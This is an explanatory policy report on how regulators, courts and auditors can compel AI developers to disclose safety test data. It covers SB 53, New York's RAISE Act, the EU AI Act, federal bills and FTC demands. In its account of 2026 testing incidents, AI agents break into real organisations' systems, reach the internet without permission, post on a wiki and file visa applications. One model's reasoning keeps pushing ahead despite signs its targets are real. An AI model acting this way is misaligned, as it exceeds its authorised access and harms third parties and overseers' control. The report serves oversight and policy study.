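# Compelled disclosure of AI safety test data to regulators, courts and external auditors

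## What safety test data are, who holds them and who can demand them

Compelled disclosure means using the law to obtain records that their holder would rather keep private. Regulators and courts have long used it on carmakers and drugmakers. In 2026 American and European authorities began to use it on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes define these models by thresholds such as the computing power used to train them.

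The authorities mostly want safety test data, meaning results, logs, transcripts and reports from tests of what a system can do, how it can fail and whether its safeguards hold. Developers run most of these tests themselves, often before a model's release and sometimes on models that they never release. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that only the company can use, so the developer usually holds the only complete record. Without access to that record, others have to take the developer's safety claims on trust.

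Once a product is in use, more evidence builds up in claims data, which are records of complaints, injuries, and warranty, insurance or legal claims about the product. For a car, these might be repair bills for a brake that keeps failing; for a chatbot, a parent's messages to customer support or the papers in a lawsuit.

### What a safety file contains

A developer's "safety file" is in practice a set of records kept in many places. The basic unit is the run, in which staff give an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line) a task and let it work, sometimes for more than a day. The run log records each command, each reply from another machine and the time of both. The transcript contains what the model read and wrote, usually including its chain of thought, the working notes it produces before acting. Each run also gets a score, which is a pass or a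 fail. Developers average the scores over many runs to produce the figures in a system card, the document describing a new model and its tests.

Safety test data also include documents other than the records of the test runs. Red-team reports come from staff and outsiders whose job is to make the system misbehave. Incident records are the alerts, internal messages and notices to affected companies that accumulate when a test goes wrong. Drafts are useful because comparing them with the final text shows what was cut. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and attached a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted some of the text, so there is a fuller version that most readers have not seen.

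Accurate test scores can miss problems that could be found in logs. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the filters would have measured only how well they work when they are on. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report.

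A summary also reflects its writer's choices about what to include. In a voluntary report to the OECD, OpenAI wrote that it publishes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" (OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). OpenAI decides what is relevant. Some selection is reasonable, since nobody could read a system card that reproduced every transcript, but readers cannot tell whether an omission is important. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) addresses this problem by separating what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request. The paper treats chains of thought as useful evidence of why an agent did what it did. Investigators' questions often come up only after the report is out, and a developer that kept only the report cannot answer them.

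Companies other than the developers also hold some of the data. Outside firms keep records of the tests they run, and a company whose systems a model has entered has its own server logs. These partial records mattered a good deal in 2026.

### Four recipients and four routes

What can be done with a safety test document depends on who receives it. A regulator can compare it with the law and with other developers' filings, but often has to keep the contents confidential. In a lawsuit, the opposing party's lawyers see the evidence first, and the judge sees what the two sides submit. An external auditor, a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or checks its safety claims, may understand the material best but usually has no power to demand it. The public, including journalists, independent researchers and customers, sees what the developer or one of these recipients releases.

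Disclosing information to one recipient does not make it available to others. For instance, serious-incident reports under the European rules go to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports do not go to the public.

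Material reaches these recipients by four routes, and the practical difference between them is what happens to a developer that refuses.

| Route | What sets it off | Usual recipient | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | The developer's own decision, or a contract that it chose to sign | Auditors, the public, sometimes a regulator | Nobody, except the other party to a contract |
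| Standing duty | A date or an event that a law specifies | A regulator, sometimes the public | The public authority that the law names, usually through penalties |
| Demand by an authority | A formal demand for particular documents or answers, such as a subpoena | The authority that made the demand | The authority, through its own fines or by asking a court to order compliance |
| Court order | A lawsuit, or an application to a judge | The opposing party and the court | The judge, through sanctions |

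A standing duty requires reporting or publication at set times or after set events, without a request. It may not cover a worrying event that its drafters did not foresee. An authority can demand records beyond those a standing duty covers, but someone there must first suspect that there is something to ask about.

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several large AI companies met President Trump and signed an accord that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord's standards are voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, so a company that falls short of them does not break the law by doing so.

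### The testing incidents of 2026

Much of what authorities demanded from AI developers in 2026 stems from one week in July. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion while it was testing them for hacking ability. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave the dates of the events behind that disclosure. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

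OpenAI told Hugging Face about its incident before it told the public. OpenAI and Anthropic also each informed the European Commission of their incidents privately before making them public, Commission officials told reporters, according to The Indian Express.

On 28 July, OpenAI added to its notice that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and into "a few" more during other tests. Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, published its own account at about the same time. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with the seven bullet points from OpenAI, whose models carried out the intrusion and which had the transcripts.

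Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Staff had found all three by 24 July. On 27 July the company notified Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

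Outside testers were the next to report incidents, and they told the developers first. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July of an incident in one of its tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, detected unusual activity in its own tests on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, according to a notice that OpenAI (2026) published on 4 August. The institute went public the same day. It counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

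Later in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic staff found a set of runs that the July search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

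Anthropic also retracted part of its July report, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. The report had based this on Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. For the fuller assessment, researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5's behaviour did not change much when researchers made it clearer that its targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's account of its beliefs. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis.

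Anyone with only the July report could not have found its mistake, because the evidence against its conclusion was in transcripts that Anthropic had not yet released. Nothing suggests the report was dishonest. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose, which seems a fair reason.

A company does not have to comply when a single member of Congress writes to ask for safety test data. Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask for logs. OpenAI's reply of 31 August pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post and several published reports. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or answered key questions, including how often its models had obtained unauthorised internet access and how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary.

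Two days later, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective supplied part of an answer. They reported some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, after reconstructing deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known for weeks. Further investigation found that the agents had used more than ten other websites, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked the company for a list of every such incident and why it had not disclosed the earlier ones. His request was also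 a letter, with a deadline of 24 September and no penalty for missing it.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October. It also set itself targets, which it can change, of six business days to publish a straightforward case, twelve for one that needs minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

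On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google told the three companies and federal authorities. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, it did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal contacted it. In Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google said its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. That reading is defensible, but Anthropic had published all of its own incidents from Irregular's tests within a week of learning of them, including one in which the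 model also stopped on its own.

On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of third parties, including some government bodies, about unwanted activity by its models, and that it would generally withhold the recipients' names, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). It later disclosed two more cases, from 3 and 6 October, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*. By then California's attorney general had issued a subpoena, and the Commission had said it might follow up more formally.

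Almost everything in this chronology reached the public without a legal order, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's July review is the best example, because the organisations it reached had noticed nothing and no authority would have known to ask. The wiki posts and the Gemini incidents count against voluntary disclosure, because in both cases the developer already knew and the public found out from somebody else. With new European rules taking effect on 2 August and American officials already asking questions, it is hard to say how voluntary any of it was, or what outsiders would have learned, and when, if nobody could compel an answer.

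## Laws that require developers to report tests and incidents without being asked

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had laws requiring developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. New York had passed one that takes effect in January 2027. How much officials learn from these laws depends on which events and documents each one covers and how much detail it requires.

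### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A computing threshold can miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently, so the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the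 definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Damage from separate incidents is not combined, so ten thousand separate intrusions costing $200,000 each would fall outside the definition despite doing $2 billion of damage in total.

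| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: the developer's written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | Before or at release |
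| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

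A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The leading companies already published system cards, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. It does not require developers to release logs or transcripts.

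Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The part of its July report that Anthropic later retracted would probably qualify, if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk at all.

The summaries of internal-use risk may be more revealing, because a model used only inside the company gets no transparency report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires these summaries but doesn't specify what they must contain. They suggest that a developer could state how long its models typically work without human steering, what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors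 that watch it. They would have developers send sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties. At present, a summary could omit all of this and apparently still comply.

Incident reports can be short too. The reporting form must include the date of the event, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer can amend its report later, but does not have to attach logs or explain the cause.

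A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It does not have to send that text to the state, but the retention rule is useful because an investigator may demand the text later.

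The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Few companies train models of this size, so the office may find it hard to give much detail without identifying one of them.

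Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right, because if a developer files nothing, the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell whether it had no incidents or decided that its incidents did not qualify.

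### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final version leaves out the original bill's third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers its fines. The final version is close to SB 53. Both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, but RAISE exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

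As introduced in January, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also repeats California's list of documents, grounds for redaction and five-year retention rule. But it gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to gain time by delaying a conclusion. As in California, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

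In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to tell the state which schedule it chose. The New York office can also make rules, and under the law it may consider requiring further information after an incident. This rulemaking power may be the most important difference, because the office can ask for more without waiting for the legislature if the first year's reports are too thin to be useful.

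Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For violations of the main duties, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The first annual summary is due in January 2028.

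### The European Union's duties

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to belong in the "systemic risk" class. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, whatever its revenue.

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found. They must give it to the AI Office on request but do not have to file it otherwise. They must also publish a summary of the training data. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013.

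Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

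The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can meet their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The duties are binding either way, so a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies.

Signatories must send the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model in the EU. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations behind that judgment, along with any work by external evaluators. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The AI Office can use these samples to check some of the developer's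 conclusions against what the model did, which regulators in California and New York can't do with the summaries they receive.

Model reports under the Code must also cover some internal use. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement to describe the model's use in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", but they find the Code as unspecific as SB 53 about which details to give.

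The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive material from the summary.

For serious incidents the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
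- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times a $1 million state penalty. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

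### Was the July incident reportable?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, state that the Hugging Face intrusion did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. They attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Their conclusion is probably right, but the part about evaluations needs a closer look.

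Assume that OpenAI's models exceeded the computing threshold. SB 53 then recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

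Nobody has reported a death or injury from the intrusion, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply. The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying, because OpenAI's models had evaded its control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the clause covers. But a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, it materialises only when harm on that scale happens, and Hugging Face suffered no such harm.

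That leaves deception, which requires no injury. The clause excludes deception of the developer only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. If a model deceived OpenAI's staff or monitors during that test, the exclusion would not obviously protect the company. It is harder to determine whether the models deceived anyone and whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Breaking out through a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive, but disguising the traffic so that a monitor would miss it might be.

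OpenAI holds the transcripts and logs that contain the evidence on this point. OpenAI also decides first whether the definition applies, and if it concludes in good faith that the definition does not apply, California receives nothing to review.

The outcome would have been the same under New York's law, because its definition is almost word for word the same as California's. Its shorter deadline of 72 hours would matter only for an incident that qualified. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so that deadline would have passed on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly. But in late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. A regulator could argue that the company had reason to believe then that a reportable incident was under way, and New York's wording supports that argument better than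 California's does.

In Europe the incident was more likely to be reportable. It may not meet the AI Act's own definition, which would require showing that the intrusion seriously harmed property or led to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better because it expressly covers cyberattacks. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI was running a test. The Code's signatories do commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. It had told the Commission privately by 21 July, but that notice may not count as a formal report under the Code.

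All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so slow detection delays the report. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't notice until late September and notified the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Even if a false tip were reportable, the time limit would have started about two months after the event. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for how quickly they must identify them.

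### Federal requests and the Defense Production Act

No federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report test results or incidents. The closest requirement came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on training, red-team results and the security of model weights. The Mercatus Center noted at the time that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

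Researchers disagree about whether the Act is a good basis for doing this again. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, listed it among the most promising existing powers for the purpose. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think it a poor basis for a mandate. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, and Title III provides loans and grants to expand production. Title VII, which Biden used, includes a power to inspect companies' records and take testimony. In their view, that power exists to help administer the rest of the Act, typically by finding weak points in supply chains. They also think compulsory vetting of AI models has too little to do with any particular defence need.

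Their argument is strongest against the plan they were writing about, which would make companies submit models for government review before release. Requiring reports is a smaller demand, and it resembles the inspection of books and records that Title VII already allows. The government could also cite the Act's declaration of policy, in which Congress tied national security to industry's ability to supply goods and services for defence and to respond to "natural or man-caused disasters". If the armed forces depend on frontier models, whether those models obey instructions seems relevant to defence.

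That reasoning is harder to apply to a permanent duty to report every serious testing incident, whatever its connection to defence. Such a duty looks like safety regulation, and a court might well expect Congress to authorise it explicitly. A one-off survey of the models that the military buys would look more like an ordinary study of the industrial base. Trump revoked the 2023 order before any court had ruled on the theory. When Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, Lawfare argued that Biden's use of it makes it harder to claim that the Act does not reach AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful. The Act is also temporary, so a reporting duty based on it would last only as long as Congress kept renewing it. At the time of Lawfare's analysis, the latest extension ran through September 2026.

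In practice, the government has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Ball and Frazier proposed that companies voluntarily give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, two or three weeks of access to a model before its general release. The leading companies were already letting the centre test their models. Participation is also voluntary under the testing agreements of May 2026 and a later executive order on early access.

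The government's language became firmer in October, after Anthropic disclosed an incident from its testing. A model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, responded that companies must disclose such incidents and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

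The statement has no statute behind it, so it is hard to read as more than a strongly worded request. Jay Clayton, the force's head, gave some support to that reading in an interview on 17 October, when he used the visa episode to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force's recommendations are due within 120 days, which means February 2027. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, told CNBC the government would not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the force was still working on national reporting standards in mid-November.

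On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their definition of an incident is much better suited to the events of 2026 than California's. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. The document also defines near-misses and opens channels for reporting them. As Hoefer describes it, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write an after-action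 report. That would produce a far better record than the "short and plain statement" California requires.

State law could make federal standards binding. SB 53 and RAISE both allow the state to designate a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but it violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. The October practices are voluntary, so they are probably not strict enough to qualify, but the standards that the task force is drafting might be.

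### Bills in Congress and the fight over state law

Two House bills would create federal reporting duties, but neither has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide which models and developers to cover. Reportable events would include attempts to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as newly found dangerous capabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong, and near-misses that did no harm only by luck. Developers would not have to report behaviour that arises solely because an evaluation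 was designed to produce it, unless the model is in production use or the behaviour suggests that it would act similarly there. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion under the bill, since it had not designed its test to make the models attack a real company.

Fines could reach $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate violation, and the Secretary could issue subpoenas to check compliance. In return, the bill would exempt reports from freedom of information requests and bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using them as evidence against the developer that filed them. Governments could not use a report's contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety.

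These restrictions respond to a real problem. A candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew, which, as Hoefer observes, is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. Companies that expect to be sued over their reports will let lawyers write them. But under the restrictions, a regulator could read about a serious failure and be unable to act on it until it had found the same facts independently. The bill preserves liability for anything that others can prove without the report, and it protects only material created solely for reporting, so the original logs would still be available.

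Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill builds on the state laws and closes some of their gaps. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the same four kinds of incident, but developers would have to report loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights even if no one was killed or injured. The Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified as a loss of control.

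A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. Developers could still redact the documents they publish but would have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of most of them. All frontier developers, including those too small to face penalties under SB 53, could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the duties.

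The most contested part of the bill is its effect on state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 and RAISE deal mainly with incident reporting and risk disclosure. An earlier draft from the same two representatives would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces the bar with a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws stand. The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

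Industry's case for a single national rule is that companies cannot easily follow differing definitions in 50 states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this argument at a debate on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The industry's argument is weaker for incident reporting than for AI law in general, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The main remaining conflict is over deadlines, and a company that files within 72 hours satisfies both laws.

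The executive branch has tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia that would have required incident reports within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate, and eight months later the White House was demanding immediate incident reports from developers.

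An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Both House bills lapse if they have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

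## Subpoenas and civil investigative demands in the United States

Reporting laws let the developer decide whether an incident qualifies and how much to write about it. With a subpoena or similar demand, an authority chooses the questions and can ask for the logs behind the answers. These powers are much older than AI and don't depend on any AI law. Between June and October 2026, state attorneys general used them on OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used them on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

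### An FTC demand from start to finish

The FTC's main tool in consumer-protection cases is the civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena that it issues during an investigation, before any lawsuit. According to ANA (2025), the American advertisers' trade association, the FTC's consumer-protection staff may use only these demands, not ordinary subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Both kinds of order can require documents and testimony, but a civil investigative demand can also require written reports and answers to questions. This is useful for investigating AI tests because some of the information investigators want may not be in any document. For example, the FTC can require a company to count how often its models reached the internet without permission, even if the company has never done so before.

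Before staff can issue a demand, the Commission must pass a resolution authorising compulsory powers, and a commissioner must sign the demand. In November 2023 the Commission approved one resolution for all its non-public investigations of products and services that use AI or claim to use it. As National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains, staff no longer have to seek a new resolution for each AI investigation. The resolution lasts ten years, so the demands of October 2026 may have been issued under it.

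The FTC can demand documents from a company without evidence of a violation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, it needs only reason to believe that the recipient has material relevant to an investigation, which the statute defines as an inquiry into whether anyone "is or has been engaged in" unfair or deceptive practices. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and set a "return date" for the answer. The statute sets no minimum period, but the time allowed must be reasonable.

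The FTC can deliver the demand to an executive or the company's main office, or send it by registered or certified mail. The company's lawyers must then meet FTC staff within 14 days, and most of the bargaining over scope happens there. The lawyers may offer a shorter date range, a list of employees whose files they will search, or delivery in stages. For test records, the company could sensibly offer a list of all its tests first and let staff pick the logs they want.

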